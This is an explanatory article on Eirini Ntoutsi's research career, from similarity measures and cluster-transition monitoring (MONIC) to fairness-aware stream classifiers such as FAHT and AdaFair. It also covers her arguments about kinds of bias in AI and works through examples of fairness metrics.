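# Eirini Ntoutsi: career and research, from data mining to trustworthy AI

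## Who is Eirini Ntoutsi, and what did she work on in Greece and at LMU Munich?

Eirini Ntoutsi is a Greek computer scientist who works on machine learning and data mining. Since August 2022 she has been Professor of Open Source Intelligence at the Bundeswehr University Munich, a university of the German armed forces, and at its Research Institute CODE, which works on cybersecurity and data. Much of her current research is about discrimination by AI systems. For roughly her first fifteen years in research, she mostly worked on other topics, especially how to detect changes in data and what to do about a model learned from the old data.

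The dates below come from Universität der Bundeswehr München's *Prof. Eirini Ntoutsi*, the university's profile of her.

- 2001: diploma in Computer Engineering and Informatics, University of Patras
- 2003: master's degree in the same subject, University of Patras
- 2008: doctorate in data mining, University of Piraeus
- 2010–2016: postdoctoral researcher, Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München (LMU)
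- 2016–2021: associate professor of Intelligent Systems, Leibniz University Hannover, and member of the L3S Research Center there
- 2021–2022: full professor of Artificial Intelligence, Freie Universität Berlin
- since 1 August 2022: Bundeswehr University Munich

Ntoutsi's early papers appear under two spellings of her first name, so a search for them needs both. Her entry in dblp, the standard computer science bibliography, is titled *Eirini Ntoutsi*. It lists most of her papers from 2004 to 2012 under Irene Ntoutsi, but her first two, from 2000 and 2002, under Eirini.

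### Some terms

Data mining means using algorithms to find patterns in large amounts of data. One common task is clustering, which groups similar records without predefined labels. For example, a shop can use it to find groups of customers with similar purchases. A classifier learns from records already labeled with the right answer, such as old loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and then predicts the answer for new ones. A set of clusters and a trained classifier are both models, or compact descriptions of the data they came from.

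In a data stream, such as card payments or website clicks, data keep arriving, so a model must learn as it goes and cannot store everything. *Knowledge Discovery in Databases II* (Ntoutsi, Schubert and Zimek, 2015), the script of a lecture course at LMU, gives the example of the particle physics laboratory CERN, where experiments generate about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) every second and about 25 petabytes are kept each year. An algorithm for such data has limited memory and little time per record, and can usually read each record only once.

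Streams also bring concept drift, a change over time in the data or in the relation between the inputs and the outcome being predicted. After a recession, people with the same salary as before may default more often, but a classifier trained on older loans will keep approving their applications. Such inputs may include protected attributes, which are personal characteristics such as gender, race or age that should not be grounds for discrimination. Protected attributes became central to Ntoutsi's work only later.

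### Patras: decision trees and a strategy game

Ntoutsi got into research as a student assistant at the Computer Technology Institute in Patras. Her task was to extend an algorithm for building decision trees, which classify a record through a series of tests, so that it could handle attributes that hold a set of values rather than one. Her adviser, Dimitrios Kalles, pointed her to Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*. She still counted it among her favourite books in 2022, when she talked about her career in Universität der Bundeswehr München's *Strengthening CODE's AI expertise*. In 2000, before she had her diploma, she published a paper on decision trees and set-valued attributes with Kalles and Athanassios Papagelis.

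For her diploma thesis, Ntoutsi trained a program to play a new strategy game. She used neural networks and reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves from the rewards its actions bring. The program learned by playing against itself and against people. Kalles and Ntoutsi published on game design and playing strategies in 2002. Her master's work, in the same department, was on text classification, which means sorting documents into categories. She needed this skill again in Munich, where she worked with product reviews.

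### Piraeus: what two models reveal about their data

Ntoutsi's page at her present lab, *Prof. Dr. Eirini Ntoutsi*, lists Yannis Theodoridis as her doctoral supervisor at Piraeus. Her thesis is in Greek, and its title translates roughly as "Similarity issues in data mining: methodologies and techniques". In it, she looked for ways to measure how similar two models are, whether they are decision trees, clusters or sets of items that often occur together. She also studied how the similarity of two models relates to the similarity of the datasets behind them. The thesis was not about data streams as such.

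One of her examples is a bank with several branches. Each branch could train a decision tree on its own loans, using the same algorithm and settings. If one tree splits first on income and another on existing debts, this suggests that the two branches serve different sorts of borrower, without the bank having to compare the loan records one by one. Comparing trees from two different years at a single branch would test for change over time.

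The inference is reliable only to the extent that other factors are controlled. Different settings can produce different decision trees from identical data, and two trees that look very different may give the same answer for nearly every applicant. Ntoutsi worked on both problems. In 2008 she and Theodoridis published a paper on how mining parameters affect the comparison of datasets through frequent itemsets (for instance, products often bought together), and another, with Alexandros Kalousis, on the semantic similarity of decision trees.

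In an early paper, *The notion of similarity in data and pattern spaces* (2004), Ntoutsi studied how changes in data relate to changes in the patterns mined from it. A supermarket, for example, might mine its till records for association rules such as "customers who buy milk tend to buy bread". New purchases arrive all the time, but redoing the mining takes a lot of computation, so it is useful to know when to do it. Ntoutsi measured changes in the baskets and changes in the rules separately to see whether the two were correlated.

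Her measure pairs every old basket with exactly one new basket, counts the products on which each pair differs, and picks the pairing with the smallest total. For example, three old baskets might hold milk and bread, bread and beer, and bread alone, while three new ones hold all three products, beer alone, and milk and bread. Pairing the two identical baskets leaves three differences among the others, and no other pairing has a smaller total. For large datasets, an established procedure called the Hungarian method finds the best pairing. She compared sets of rules in much the same way, with a separate penalty for a product that moves from the "if" side of a rule to the "then" side.

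Ntoutsi then generated 100 random baskets over ten products, altered 10% of them, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and mined the rules again each time. She averaged the results over ten runs of each experiment. The distance between the old and new baskets grew linearly, while the distance between the old and new rules grew at first and levelled off once about half of the baskets had changed. She concluded that beyond this point the new rules do not differ significantly from the ones already extracted.

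That conclusion seems too generous. A flat curve means that further changes to the data don't move the rules any further from the originals, but by then the rules are already about as far away as they will get. If anything, this is a reason to redo the mining early. The baskets were also random, so they contained no real buying habits, and it is hard to know how much of the result would carry over to an actual supermarket.

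Ntoutsi was also surprised that the measured distance between the datasets did not keep growing as she altered more products within each changed basket. It was smallest when she had altered those baskets completely. She explained that the method re-pairs the baskets to minimise the total distance, so an altered basket can be matched with a different old basket that it happens to resemble. She described the work as preliminary, which is fair, but it does show that any measure comparing two whole datasets can miss how individual records changed.

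### MONIC: following clusters over time

MONIC, short for "monitoring clusters", follows individual records as clusters change. Myra Spiliopoulou, Ntoutsi, Theodoridis and René Schult presented it in 2006 at KDD, a major data mining conference, and it is probably the best-known work from Ntoutsi's years in Greece. The motivating case is an analyst who sees that a customer group from last year is missing this year, and wants to know whether those customers have left or moved into other groups. The analyst also wants to know whether a new group consists of new customers or of old ones whose tastes have shifted. In *MONIC and Followups on Modeling and Monitoring Cluster Transitions* (2013), Spiliopoulou, Ntoutsi and colleagues looked back on the method and argued that data mining should describe change as well as adapt to it.

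The analyst begins by clustering the data at one date and again at a later one. MONIC treats a cluster simply as the set of records in it, so it does not matter much which clustering algorithm produced the groups, provided that each record belongs to only one of them. For every old cluster X and every new cluster Y, the method then computes

overlap(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X|

which is the share of X's records that are now in Y. Only records that exist at both dates count. If 20 of an old cluster's 100 customers have dropped out of the data in the meantime, the calculation runs over the other 80.

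What the overlaps mean depends on thresholds. Atif and Leisch (2022), in *clusTransition*, a software package that implements MONIC in the programming language R, use a survival threshold of between 0.5 and 1 and a separate one for splits. Their rules come to this:

| Transition | Condition |
|---|---|
| Survival | One new cluster holds more than the survival threshold of the old cluster's records, and no other old cluster passes that threshold for the same new cluster |
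| Absorption (merging) | Two or more old clusters pass the survival threshold for the same new cluster |
| Split | Several new clusters each hold more than the split threshold of the old cluster's records, and together they hold more than the survival threshold |
| Disappearance | None of the above applies to the old cluster |
| Emergence | A new cluster does not result from any transition of an old one |

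If an old cluster has 100 records, all still in the data at the later date, and 60 of them are now in one new cluster, the overlap is 0.6. With a survival threshold of 0.5, the old cluster has survived. It would count as absorbed if more than half of another old cluster's records were also in that new cluster. If instead 45 of the 100 records are in one new cluster and 40 are in another, neither share reaches 0.5. But both exceed 0.3, the default split threshold in Atif and Leisch's package, and together they make 0.85, so the old cluster has split.

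However, the default survival threshold in that package is 0.8, so the first cluster's overlap of 0.6 is no longer enough for it to survive. If 35 of the remaining 40 records are together in a second new cluster, the old cluster counts as split. If the 40 are scattered in small numbers, it counts as having disappeared, even though 60 of its members are still together. The split into 45 and 40 counts as a split at either threshold. An analyst who reports that a customer group has vanished should therefore also report the threshold, and preferably try a few others.

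MONIC then checks each surviving cluster for internal changes in size, tightness or position. Atif and Leisch measure movement as the distance between the old and new centres, divided by the smaller of the two radii. A series of these comparisons gives the lifetime of each cluster and some idea of how stable the whole population of clusters is. The work per step grows only with the square of the number of clusters, and MONIC can discard the earlier clusterings after each comparison.

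The overlap measures only how much of the old cluster ends up in the new one. Suppose the 60 customers are now in a new cluster of 5,000. Their old cluster has an overlap of 0.6 and counts as a survivor, even though those customers make up only 1.2% of the new cluster. The size check would at least show the growth. *Dynamic Cluster Analysis to Detect and Track Novelty in Network Telescopes* (2024), which adapts MONIC to groups of internet addresses, adds a backward overlap, the share of the new cluster that comes from the old one. An old cluster then survives only if it also supplies most of the new one.

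A further difficulty goes back to the thesis. Some clustering algorithms, including the popular k-means, start from arbitrarily chosen centres, so two runs on the same data can give different groups. Because MONIC compares two clusterings and takes both as given, it would then report splits and mergers in a population that had not changed.

The 2006 test traced how the main themes within data mining rose and changed, using publications on database applications from 1998 to 2004 in the digital archive of the ACM, a computing society. Other researchers were slow to pick the method up. Spiliopoulou and colleagues counted one citation in 2006, 11 in 2007, and then 15 to 30 a year, for a total of 141 by 2013. The citing papers' topics included communities in social networks, topics in streams of text, and groups of moving objects. Spiliopoulou, Ntoutsi and Theodoridis also kept working on the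 method. *FINGERPRINT* (Ntoutsi, Spiliopoulou and Theodoridis, 2012) addressed how to keep an overview of all the changes MONIC records when it runs for a long time.

### LMU Munich: streams with many attributes

In 2010 Ntoutsi went to Munich on a fellowship from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which brings foreign researchers to Germany. She joined the LMU group of Hans-Peter Kriegel, one of the most prominent researchers in data mining. LMU's *Prof. Dr. Hans-Peter Kriegel (em.)* lists his 2015 Innovation Award from SIGKDD, the ACM's data mining group, and describes him as the most cited German computer scientist. In his group, Ntoutsi worked on high-dimensional data streams and the stability of models.

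High-dimensional data, which have many attributes per record, are hard to cluster. Two customers may travel in similar ways but differ in everything else, and comparing them across 200 attributes hides the similarity. Projected clustering therefore looks for groups that are close together in only some of the attributes, and the relevant attributes may differ from one group to the next. Data streams make this harder because both the groups and the attributes that define them can change. Ntoutsi worked on this problem with Kriegel, Peer Kröger and Arthur Zimek from 2010, first by updating an existing clustering method as new data came in. In 2012 the four of them and Themis Palpanas presented a density-based method for high-dimensional streams at SDM, another data mining conference. Zimek remained a co-author long after she left LMU.

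Density-based clustering treats a cluster as a region where records lie close together, surrounded by regions where they are sparse. It does not require the number of clusters in advance and can set stray records aside as noise. Ntoutsi and her co-lecturers explained to their students that this approach is difficult to use on data streams, because such a cluster consists of all its points and a stream has too many to keep. As a solution, they taught DenStream, which other researchers had published in 2006. It replaces the points with many small summaries called micro-clusters, each holding a weight and a few running sums, enough to compute a centre and a radius. A new record joins the nearest established micro-cluster if the radius stays within a limit. Otherwise, it joins a provisional one or starts its own. When a user requests the clusters, DenStream runs a modified version of DBSCAN,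 a standard density-based algorithm, on the established micro-clusters.

Old records count for less and less. The usual fading function is

f(t) = 2^(−λt)

where t is the age of a record and λ sets the speed. With λ = 1 a record loses half its weight in every unit of time. If a micro-cluster has a weight of 8, needs at least 5 to keep its place and receives nothing new for one unit, its weight drops to 4 and the algorithm deletes it. A provisional micro-cluster that keeps attracting records can rise to take such a place. This matters because on a stream today's outliers may be the first members of tomorrow's cluster.

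### Opinions that go out of date

The same fading works for classifiers, and Ntoutsi applied it with Spiliopoulou, Max Zimmermann and others to streams of opinions such as product reviews. One of their papers, from 2015, was on ageing versions of multinomial naive Bayes, a simple, old classifier for text. The ordinary version counts how often each word occurs in positive and in negative reviews, and assigns a new review to the class whose counts better fit its words. On a stream, these counts only grow. If a word appeared 80 times in praise three years ago and 15 times in complaints this year, the ordinary classifier still treats it as a sign of praise. If each count loses half its weight every year, the 80 shrink to 10, and the word counts as a sign of complaint because of the 15 recent uses.

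If λ is high, fading discards evidence about rare words before enough has built up, and about words that disappear and later return, such as seasonal ones, but if λ is low, the classifier relies too much on old data. Few people who express an opinion online also label it as positive or negative, so in 2014 Ntoutsi, Zimmermann and Spiliopoulou combined forgetting with semi-supervised learning, which uses a small number of labelled examples and a larger number of unlabelled ones. Unlike MONIC, the ageing classifier adapts its predictions to change without showing users what changed.

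At LMU, Ntoutsi also wrote a series of papers on recommender systems with Kostas Stefanidis. Several of them used clustering to find users with similar tastes, including for recommendations to whole groups. She also helped bioarchaeologists analyse isotopes in finds from an Alpine passage. Her work on stream classifiers led most directly to her later research. She continued it in Hannover, where she moved in 2016, and began to study whether classifiers that adapt to changing data also treat people fairly.

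## How did she come to fairness in Hannover and Berlin?

Wenbin Zhang, a doctoral student from the University of Maryland, visited Ntoutsi's group in Hannover from the winter semester of 2017–18 to the summer of 2018. AIML's *Team*, the staff page of her present lab, gives his topic as online fairness, or keeping a model fair while it learns from a stream of data. His visit is probably the earliest dated sign of her move into fairness. In 2018 she and her doctoral student Vasileios Iosifidis also presented a workshop paper on biased training data. AIML's *BIAS*, a page about a project on discrimination that began in December 2018, lists four fairness papers from August to December 2019.

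Her reason for taking up the subject is less clear. In her 2022 interview with Universität der Bundeswehr München, Ntoutsi went through her career post by post without giving one. She did say that AI can pose risks to individuals and groups, and that "we have the responsibility to understand and mitigate its risks". That explains why she worked on fairness in 2022, but not why she began five years earlier. The workshop paper acknowledges two existing grants, one of them for classifying streams of opinions, so money for her older research helped pay for the new work.

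### Adding women to the training data

In the workshop paper *Dealing with Bias via Data Augmentation in Supervised Learning Scenarios*, Iosifidis and Ntoutsi used US census records from the mid-1990s to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Classifiers often got this wrong for women who did. Deleting the gender column would not have solved the problem, because other entries, such as "wife" or "husband", also reveal gender.

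They tried two ways of adding records for the under-represented group. One duplicates existing records at random. The other, SMOTE, creates new records that lie between an existing record and its nearest neighbours.

The training set had 20,348 men and 9,768 women, so SMOTE created 10,580 artificial records of women to even out the numbers. Few of the real women had high incomes, and only 232 of the artificial ones did, so the classifier got thousands of extra examples of low-earning women but almost none of the high-earning women it was misclassifying. When Iosifidis and Ntoutsi instead balanced gender within the high-income class, they added 7,585 artificial high-earning women, and the classifiers recognised more of the real ones. Overall performance hardly changed. For naive Bayes, the AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.902 to 0.895.

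### How to measure a gap between groups

The workshop paper compared the share of correct answers for each group. The 2019 papers use formal measures of group fairness, a family of measures that compare a model's decisions or errors between groups of people. For loans, with men and women as the groups, three common ones are:

- **Statistical parity:** the share of men accepted minus the share of women accepted.
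- **Equal opportunity:** the difference between the true positive rates, which are the shares of creditworthy men and creditworthy women accepted.
- **Equalized odds:** |difference in false positive rates| + |difference in false negative rates|. A false positive is an acceptance that should have been a rejection, and a false negative is the reverse. The sum runs from 0 to 2, and 0 means no discrimination.

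These measures can give different results for the same decisions. Suppose a bank accepts 30 of 50 men and 15 of 50 women. The statistical parity gap is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. But if 40 of the men and 20 of the women were creditworthy, including everyone accepted, then the bank has accepted 75% of the creditworthy applicants of each sex and nobody else, so the other two measures are both zero. Whether the bank has discriminated depends on whether one also objects to the difference in creditworthiness, which may come from past discrimination.

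### FAHT: a decision tree for streams

Zhang's visit led to FAHT, the Fairness-Aware Hoeffding Tree. An ordinary decision tree needs the whole dataset to choose its splits. A Hoeffding tree, which Pedro Domingos and Geoff Hulten introduced in 2000, reads each record once and keeps only running counts. It splits a branch when the best attribute scores far enough above the others, and the required margin shrinks as records accumulate.

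"Best" normally means the highest information gain, or how much better the split separates the accepted from the rejected. Zhang and Ntoutsi (2019), in *FAHT*, added a fairness gain:

FG(D, A) = |Disc(D)| − Σ (|Dᵥ| / |D|) × |Disc(Dᵥ)|

Disc is the statistical parity gap, D is the set of records at that point in the tree, and the Dᵥ are the subsets that a split on attribute A would create. The fairness gain is the gap before the split minus the average gap across the subsets, weighted by their size. The algorithm ranks possible splits by the product of fairness gain and information gain, highest first.

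In the bank example, the gap is 0.3. Split A has an information gain of 0.10 and cuts the gap by 0.2, so it scores 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.020. Split B has an information gain of 0.12 but cuts the gap by only 0.05, so it scores 0.006. A plain Hoeffding tree would choose B, while FAHT chooses A. Zhang and Ntoutsi multiplied the gains rather than adding them because they are on different scales, and one could outweigh the other in a sum. Multiplying also gives a negative score to any split that widens the gap.

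The rule has an odd exception when the fairness gain is exactly zero, in which case the score is the information gain alone. If split B had not changed the gap, it would have scored 0.12 and easily beaten A. An exact zero is presumably rare in large datasets, so this may not matter much in practice.

A more serious problem is that the formula measures gaps inside the branches, not in the decisions the tree will make. Suppose a split on working hours sends 40 men and 10 women down one branch, where 70% of each sex were accepted in the past, and 10 men and 40 women down the other, where 20% of each were. The gap inside each branch is zero, so the fairness gain is the full 0.3. But if the tree stops there and gives everyone in a branch the majority answer, it accepts 40 of the 50 men and 10 of the 50 women, a gap of 0.6, which is twice the gap in the data.

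So it takes experiments to show whether FAHT reduces discrimination. Zhang and Ntoutsi used two census datasets, Adult (about 49,000 people) and Census (about 299,000), again to predict whether a person's income was over $50,000. Each tree predicted a person's income class before learning from the correct answer.

| | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | Census: accuracy | Census: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
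| Hoeffding tree | 83.91% | 22.59% | 95.06% | 6.84% |
| FAHT | 81.83% | 16.29% | 94.28% | 3.20% |

FAHT cut the gap by more than a quarter on Adult and by half on Census. An older fairness criterion, which Faisal Kamiran and colleagues had designed for static data, made no difference on Adult, where it left a gap of 22.61%. FAHT lost little accuracy. The paper mistakenly gives the relative loss on Census as 8.20%, when its own figures put it at 0.82%.

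The Census result is weaker than it looks, though. About 6% of the people in that dataset earned over $50,000, so a program that answered "no" for everyone would be correct about 94% of the time and have no gap. FAHT was only about half a percentage point more accurate than such a program.

Women gained on only one of the two datasets. Zhang and Ntoutsi compared the two trees' predictions for women, and the cases where the trees disagreed split 523 to 310 on Adult but 564 to 963, the opposite way, on Census. On one dataset, therefore, FAHT predicted a high income for fewer women than the plain tree did, and the gap between men and women shrank only because high-income predictions for men fell even more.

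They also tried to explain why, on the Adult dataset, the plain tree split first on capital gains and FAHT on age. They argue that capital gains reflect the advantage men have in the data, while income rises with age for both sexes. The correlations they report don't really support this, since gender is slightly more correlated with age (−0.09) than with capital gains (−0.05).

Finally, both datasets were static. Zhang and Ntoutsi shuffled the records and fed them in one at a time, so the experiments tested learning in a single pass but included no real concept drift. *Online and Customizable Fairness-aware Learning* (2020) accordingly presents FAHT as a method for stationary streams, where the underlying pattern stays the same, and adds a separate algorithm for streams that change.

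### AdaFair: fairness when one outcome is rare

The trouble with the Census data is class imbalance, which means that one outcome is much rarer than the other. Imagine 1,000 loan applicants, 100 of them qualified, and a model that rejects them all. It is 90% accurate and treats every group alike, but it is useless. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi (2019), in *AdaFair*, argued that existing methods drifted towards this kind of fairness because they judged a model by its overall error. They used the balanced error rate instead:

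BER = 1 − ½ × (true positive rate + true negative rate)

The true negative rate is the share of unqualified applicants the model rejects. The model that rejects everyone has a BER of 1 − ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

AdaFair builds on AdaBoost, a standard algorithm that trains a series of simple classifiers, here decision trees with a single split, and combines their votes. After each round, AdaBoost gives more weight to the records that the latest classifier got wrong, so they count more when the next one is trained. AdaFair adds an extra weight for unfairness. It compares the two groups' error rates under the combined vote of all the classifiers trained so far, separately for qualified and unqualified people. If one group's error rate is higher by more than a set tolerance, its misclassified members get the extra weight.

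For example, suppose that after ten rounds the combined model wrongly rejects 50% of qualified women and 30% of qualified men. The gap is 0.2. AdaFair then takes each qualified woman whom the latest classifier wrongly rejected and multiplies her weight by 1.2, on top of the usual increase. If the gap later closes, the extra weight disappears, and if qualified men are wrongly rejected more often, they get it instead. AdaFair also gives more weight to mistakes that a classifier made with high confidence.

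In its last step, AdaFair selects how many of the classifiers to keep, counting from the first. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi recommend the number that minimises the sum of the balanced error rate and the equalized odds gap.

They call the fairness measure cumulative because it covers the whole model built so far. When they measured only the latest classifier instead, the extra weights varied widely from round to round, and the final gap was 52 percentage points higher on Adult and 45 points higher on Census.

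They tested AdaFair on four datasets: Adult, Census, a Portuguese bank's marketing records, and Compass, which concerns reoffending in Broward County, Florida. They compared it with plain AdaBoost; SMOTEBoost, which corrects for imbalance but not unfairness; and two fairness methods, one by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues and one by Emmanouil Krasanakis and colleagues. The results are averages over ten random splits into training and test data.

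The contrast was sharpest on Census. AdaFair and Krasanakis's method both reduced the equalized odds gap to 2%, compared with 28% for AdaBoost and 36% for SMOTEBoost. But Krasanakis's method found fewer than 20% of the high earners in either group, while AdaFair found over 80%. SMOTEBoost's large gap also shows that correcting the imbalance alone does not make a model fair.

Krasanakis's method had a gap about 3 points smaller than AdaFair's on Adult, though it found far fewer high earners. On Compass, where the two outcomes are about equally common, Krasanakis's method was slightly ahead on both fairness and balanced accuracy. AdaFair is therefore mainly useful when one outcome is rare.

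Much of AdaFair's lead also seems to come from its last step, choosing the number of classifiers by balanced error, rather than from the fairness weights. On the bank data, its true positive rate was about 33 points higher than that of the next-best fairness method, but 56 points lower when Iosifidis and Ntoutsi used ordinary error for that step instead. The rival methods might also have done much better if they had been optimized for balanced error.

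Both authors kept developing the method. dblp lists their 2020 paper on FABBOO, which tackles fairness and class imbalance in data streams. With Arjun Roy, another of Ntoutsi's doctoral students, they extended AdaFair to statistical parity and equal opportunity in *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* (2022). The paper lists three remaining tasks: correcting the imbalance during training rather than afterwards, choosing the best number of boosting rounds while training is under way, and drawing on legal ideas about combined discrimination. Ntoutsi later studied combined discrimination with Roy.

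Iosifidis, a doctoral student until July 2020, combined the group's older work on scarce labels with fairness in his thesis, "Semi-supervised learning and fairness-aware learning under class imbalance". Tai Le Quy, a doctoral student from 2016 to 2023, also turned to fairness. In 2019 he and Ntoutsi were publishing on taxi demand, but his thesis is on fairness-aware machine learning in education. Their papers leading up to it covered predicting student performance and dividing students fairly into groups of limited size.

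### A survey and two projects

In 2020 Ntoutsi published *Bias in data-driven artificial intelligence systems*, an introductory survey, with 22 co-authors. She was first and corresponding author. Her co-authors included lawyers, social scientists and Krasanakis, who had developed a competing method to AdaFair.

The survey has three main parts. The first, on understanding bias, covers how bias arises in society and enters the data, and how to define fairness formally. The second, on mitigating bias, covers changes to the data, the learning algorithm or the finished model's output. The workshop paper's artificial women are a change to the data, while FAHT and AdaFair change the learning algorithm. The third, on accounting for bias, covers planning for it when collecting data and explaining a model's decisions afterwards in terms people can understand. The survey also raises the legal question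 of whether one may alter data to make a model fairer when EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate.

Later authors have used it as an introduction, much as its subtitle suggests. The guide *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) cites it repeatedly. *Interdisciplinary Perspectives on the (Un)fairness of Artificial Intelligence* cites it for the general point that training data often reflect existing inequalities, which models may perpetuate.

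NoBIAS, a European training network for 15 doctoral students in computer science, law and social science, funded the survey. The network ran from January 2020 into 2024. Its objectives were to understand bias in data, mitigate it in algorithms and account for it in results, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a summary on CORDIS, the EU's research website. These objectives match the survey's structure. AIML's *NoBIAS* lists three of the students as members of Ntoutsi's team: Siamak Ghodsi, Alaa Elobaid and Simone Fabbrizzi.

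One finding shows why the network included lawyers. Many fairness methods need data on people's race, but the law restricts its use. Project manager Gourab Kumar Patro reported in CORDIS's *Fairness awareness training helps researchers reduce AI bias* that a NoBIAS researcher had found a lawful way to collect this data, provided it is used only to reduce bias in the algorithm and not to select people.

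Sources disagree about who ran NoBIAS. *Ethical and legal standards for artificial intelligence*, an undated page from L3S, Ntoutsi's research centre in Hannover, names her as coordinator and Iosifidis as project leader. CORDIS and the NoBIAS website name Wolfgang Nejdl, the director of L3S. Most likely, Ntoutsi coordinated the network at first and Nejdl took over when she left for Berlin in 2021.

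The BIAS project was smaller and based at Leibniz University Hannover. It brought together philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists, and the Volkswagen Foundation funded it from December 2018 to December 2022. Ntoutsi was one of its lead researchers, and Roy was the doctoral student on her team. Her group's topics included bias from rare classes, which AdaFair addresses, and fairness when data change over time, which is the aim of FAHT.

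### Berlin and counterfactual explanations

Ntoutsi was at Freie Universität Berlin only from 2021 until the end of July 2022, and she commuted from Munich, where she already lived. The university described her group's research directions as continuous learning from changing data, responsible AI, and creative AI, which generates new data and solutions. Responsible AI included explanation as well as fairness.

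Philip Naumann wrote his master's thesis with Ntoutsi in the winter of 2020–21 and became her doctoral student in March 2021. Their paper *Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation* appeared that September at ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference. A counterfactual explanation describes which changes to an input would have changed a model's decision. A rejected loan applicant, for example, might be told, "With €5,000 more income, you would have got the loan."

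Such advice can be hard to follow if it lists several changes at once. An applicant who needs both a qualification and a better-paid job will probably find it easier to get the job after the qualification. A sequential counterfactual therefore puts the changes in order, and a consequence-aware one also accounts for how each step affects the next.

Naumann's doctoral topic was counterfactual fairness, which is a different idea despite the name. A model is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have made the same decision had a protected attribute, such as gender, been different, along with everything that depends on it. The group's staff page lists him as a doctoral student only until May 2022.

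Yi Cai, another doctoral student from the Berlin period, worked on explaining why a classifier assigns a text to one category rather than another. Cai and Ntoutsi published on this in 2021 with Arthur Zimek, Ntoutsi's former colleague from LMU.

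## What does she argue about bias, discrimination and the law?

Ntoutsi thinks the word "bias" is used too narrowly in recent writing on AI, where it usually means discrimination. In *The Multifaced Nature of Bias in AI* (2025), her chapter in the German volume "Maschinen wie wir?" ("Machines like us?"), she argues that a bias is a leaning in some direction and is neither good nor bad in itself. Some biases help a system learn, some make it less reliable, and some discriminate against people. She made the same case in her talk *The multifaceted nature of bias in AI* to the EU AI Fairness Cluster in Brussels in October 2025.

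### Three kinds of bias

The useful kind is mainly inductive bias, the assumptions a learning algorithm needs in order to generalise from examples to new cases. Suppose a bank's records show that a customer earning €20,000 defaulted, while customers earning €40,000 and €60,000 repaid. The records don't show whether a customer earning €50,000 will repay. The k-nearest-neighbours algorithm assumes that similar cases have similar outcomes, so it predicts repayment. Without any assumptions, an algorithm would have no basis for predicting repayment rather than default. Ntoutsi takes this point from Tom Mitchell, whose textbook she read as a student in Patras, and adds that the assumption has to fit the problem.

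The second kind weakens robustness, a model's ability to work well in different contexts. Her examples come from STELAR, an EU project on agricultural data, which includes identifying crops in satellite images. A classifier trained on German fields may perform poorly in Greece, where the same crops look different because the climate is warmer. It may also overlook rare crops, and clouds can spoil measurements of leaf cover. The labels come from a European dataset that gives each field one crop per year, so they can leave out crop rotation or a sudden pest outbreak.

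The third kind harms people. COMPAS, a US program that predicts reoffending, overestimated the risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants. Amazon's tool for ranking job applicants marked down CVs that contained words such as "women's". Ntoutsi gives two main causes. Data carry over human prejudices, and standard algorithms minimise overall error without checking how that error is distributed across groups.

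These are perhaps three effects of bias rather than three kinds, because one bias can have several of them. The chapter lists class imbalance under robustness, since a classifier easily misses a rare crop. In Ntoutsi's first fairness paper, the rare cases were women with high incomes, and missing them was discrimination. In her Brussels slides, she accepts that poor robustness can lead to discrimination, but warns that better robustness does not always bring better fairness. The slides give no example, but a bank could, for instance, train a model on loan records from every region so that it predicts past decisions equally well everywhere. If loan officers in every region had been too hard on women, the model would reproduce their bias.

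### Two other views of bias

*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) already used "bias" neutrally, to mean a systematic deviation from a target, and kept "fairness" for the moral judgement. In *Defining bias in AI-systems*, Lindloff and Siegert (2025) argue that an unbiased model can be unfair. They imagine a single curriculum based on data from every child in the world. The data would represent everyone, but the curriculum would still fail many disabled children. Fairness can therefore require treating people differently, which they call "good" bias. In their account, discrimination is different treatment on irrelevant grounds.

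Ntoutsi uses "useful bias" to mean an assumption that makes learning possible, while they mean a moral allowance for people's needs. Their final scheme also has no obvious place for the crop classifier, which misclassifies Greek fields without being unfair to anyone.

Lindloff and Siegert cite Ntoutsi's 2020 survey among works that seek fairness through equal treatment. That description doesn't fit her own methods well. AdaFair, for instance, uses extra weights to treat groups differently so that their results are more equal. Lindloff and Siegert's test of relevance also doesn't settle the hard cases. Unbroken work experience is relevant to many jobs, but asking for it disadvantages women who took time off for children.

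Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, by contrast, treats unfairness and poor robustness as one problem. Mehta defines bias as

I(Ŷ; A | Y)

which measures how much a model's prediction Ŷ still depends on an attribute A once the correct answer Y is known. If A is gender, this measures unfairness. If A is the country, it measures the crop classifier's trouble in Greece. Mehta argues that two problems with the same amount of bias will have similar accuracy for their worst-off groups, as long as the data overlap enough, and that a remedy for one should then work for the other.

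If this were right, Ntoutsi's distinction would matter less in practice, but the evidence is shaky. Mehta reports that the worst-off groups in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, and in the Adult census data differed in accuracy by 3.7 points, close to the predicted 4.1. But the same paper's results for ordinary training show accuracies of 47.2% and 71.2% for those groups, a difference of 24 points.

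The definition is also a problem because it gives a bias of zero exactly when both groups have the same error rates (equalized odds), which a bank can achieve while accepting twice as many men as women. Mehta's unification therefore works only for people who have already chosen one idea of fairness, and Ntoutsi denies that there is a single right one.

### Why fairness has no single definition

Ntoutsi's chapter says that definitions of fairness are often mutually exclusive, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose 60% of male loan applicants and 30% of female applicants are creditworthy. A model accepts a share t of the creditworthy applicants and a share f of the others. Equalized odds requires t and f to be the same for both sexes, so the acceptance rates are:

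- men: 0.6t + 0.4f
- women: 0.3t + 0.7f

The difference is 0.3(t − f). Statistical parity, or equal acceptance rates, requires this to be zero, so t must equal f. But then the model accepts creditworthy people no more often than others, which is no better than choosing at random. So no useful model can meet both definitions when the groups differ in this way.

Someone therefore has to choose, and Ntoutsi thinks the choice depends on context and values. She also calls fairness "a moving target" because society, technology and the law all change, and gives the EU's AI Act as one example. She concludes that developers must keep monitoring and adjusting a system after deployment.

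This seems right, but the chapter doesn't explain how to do it. Software can detect that loan applicants have changed, but loan records don't show whether people's idea of a fair loan decision has changed, so the monitoring has to include a regular human review of which definition of fairness to use.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

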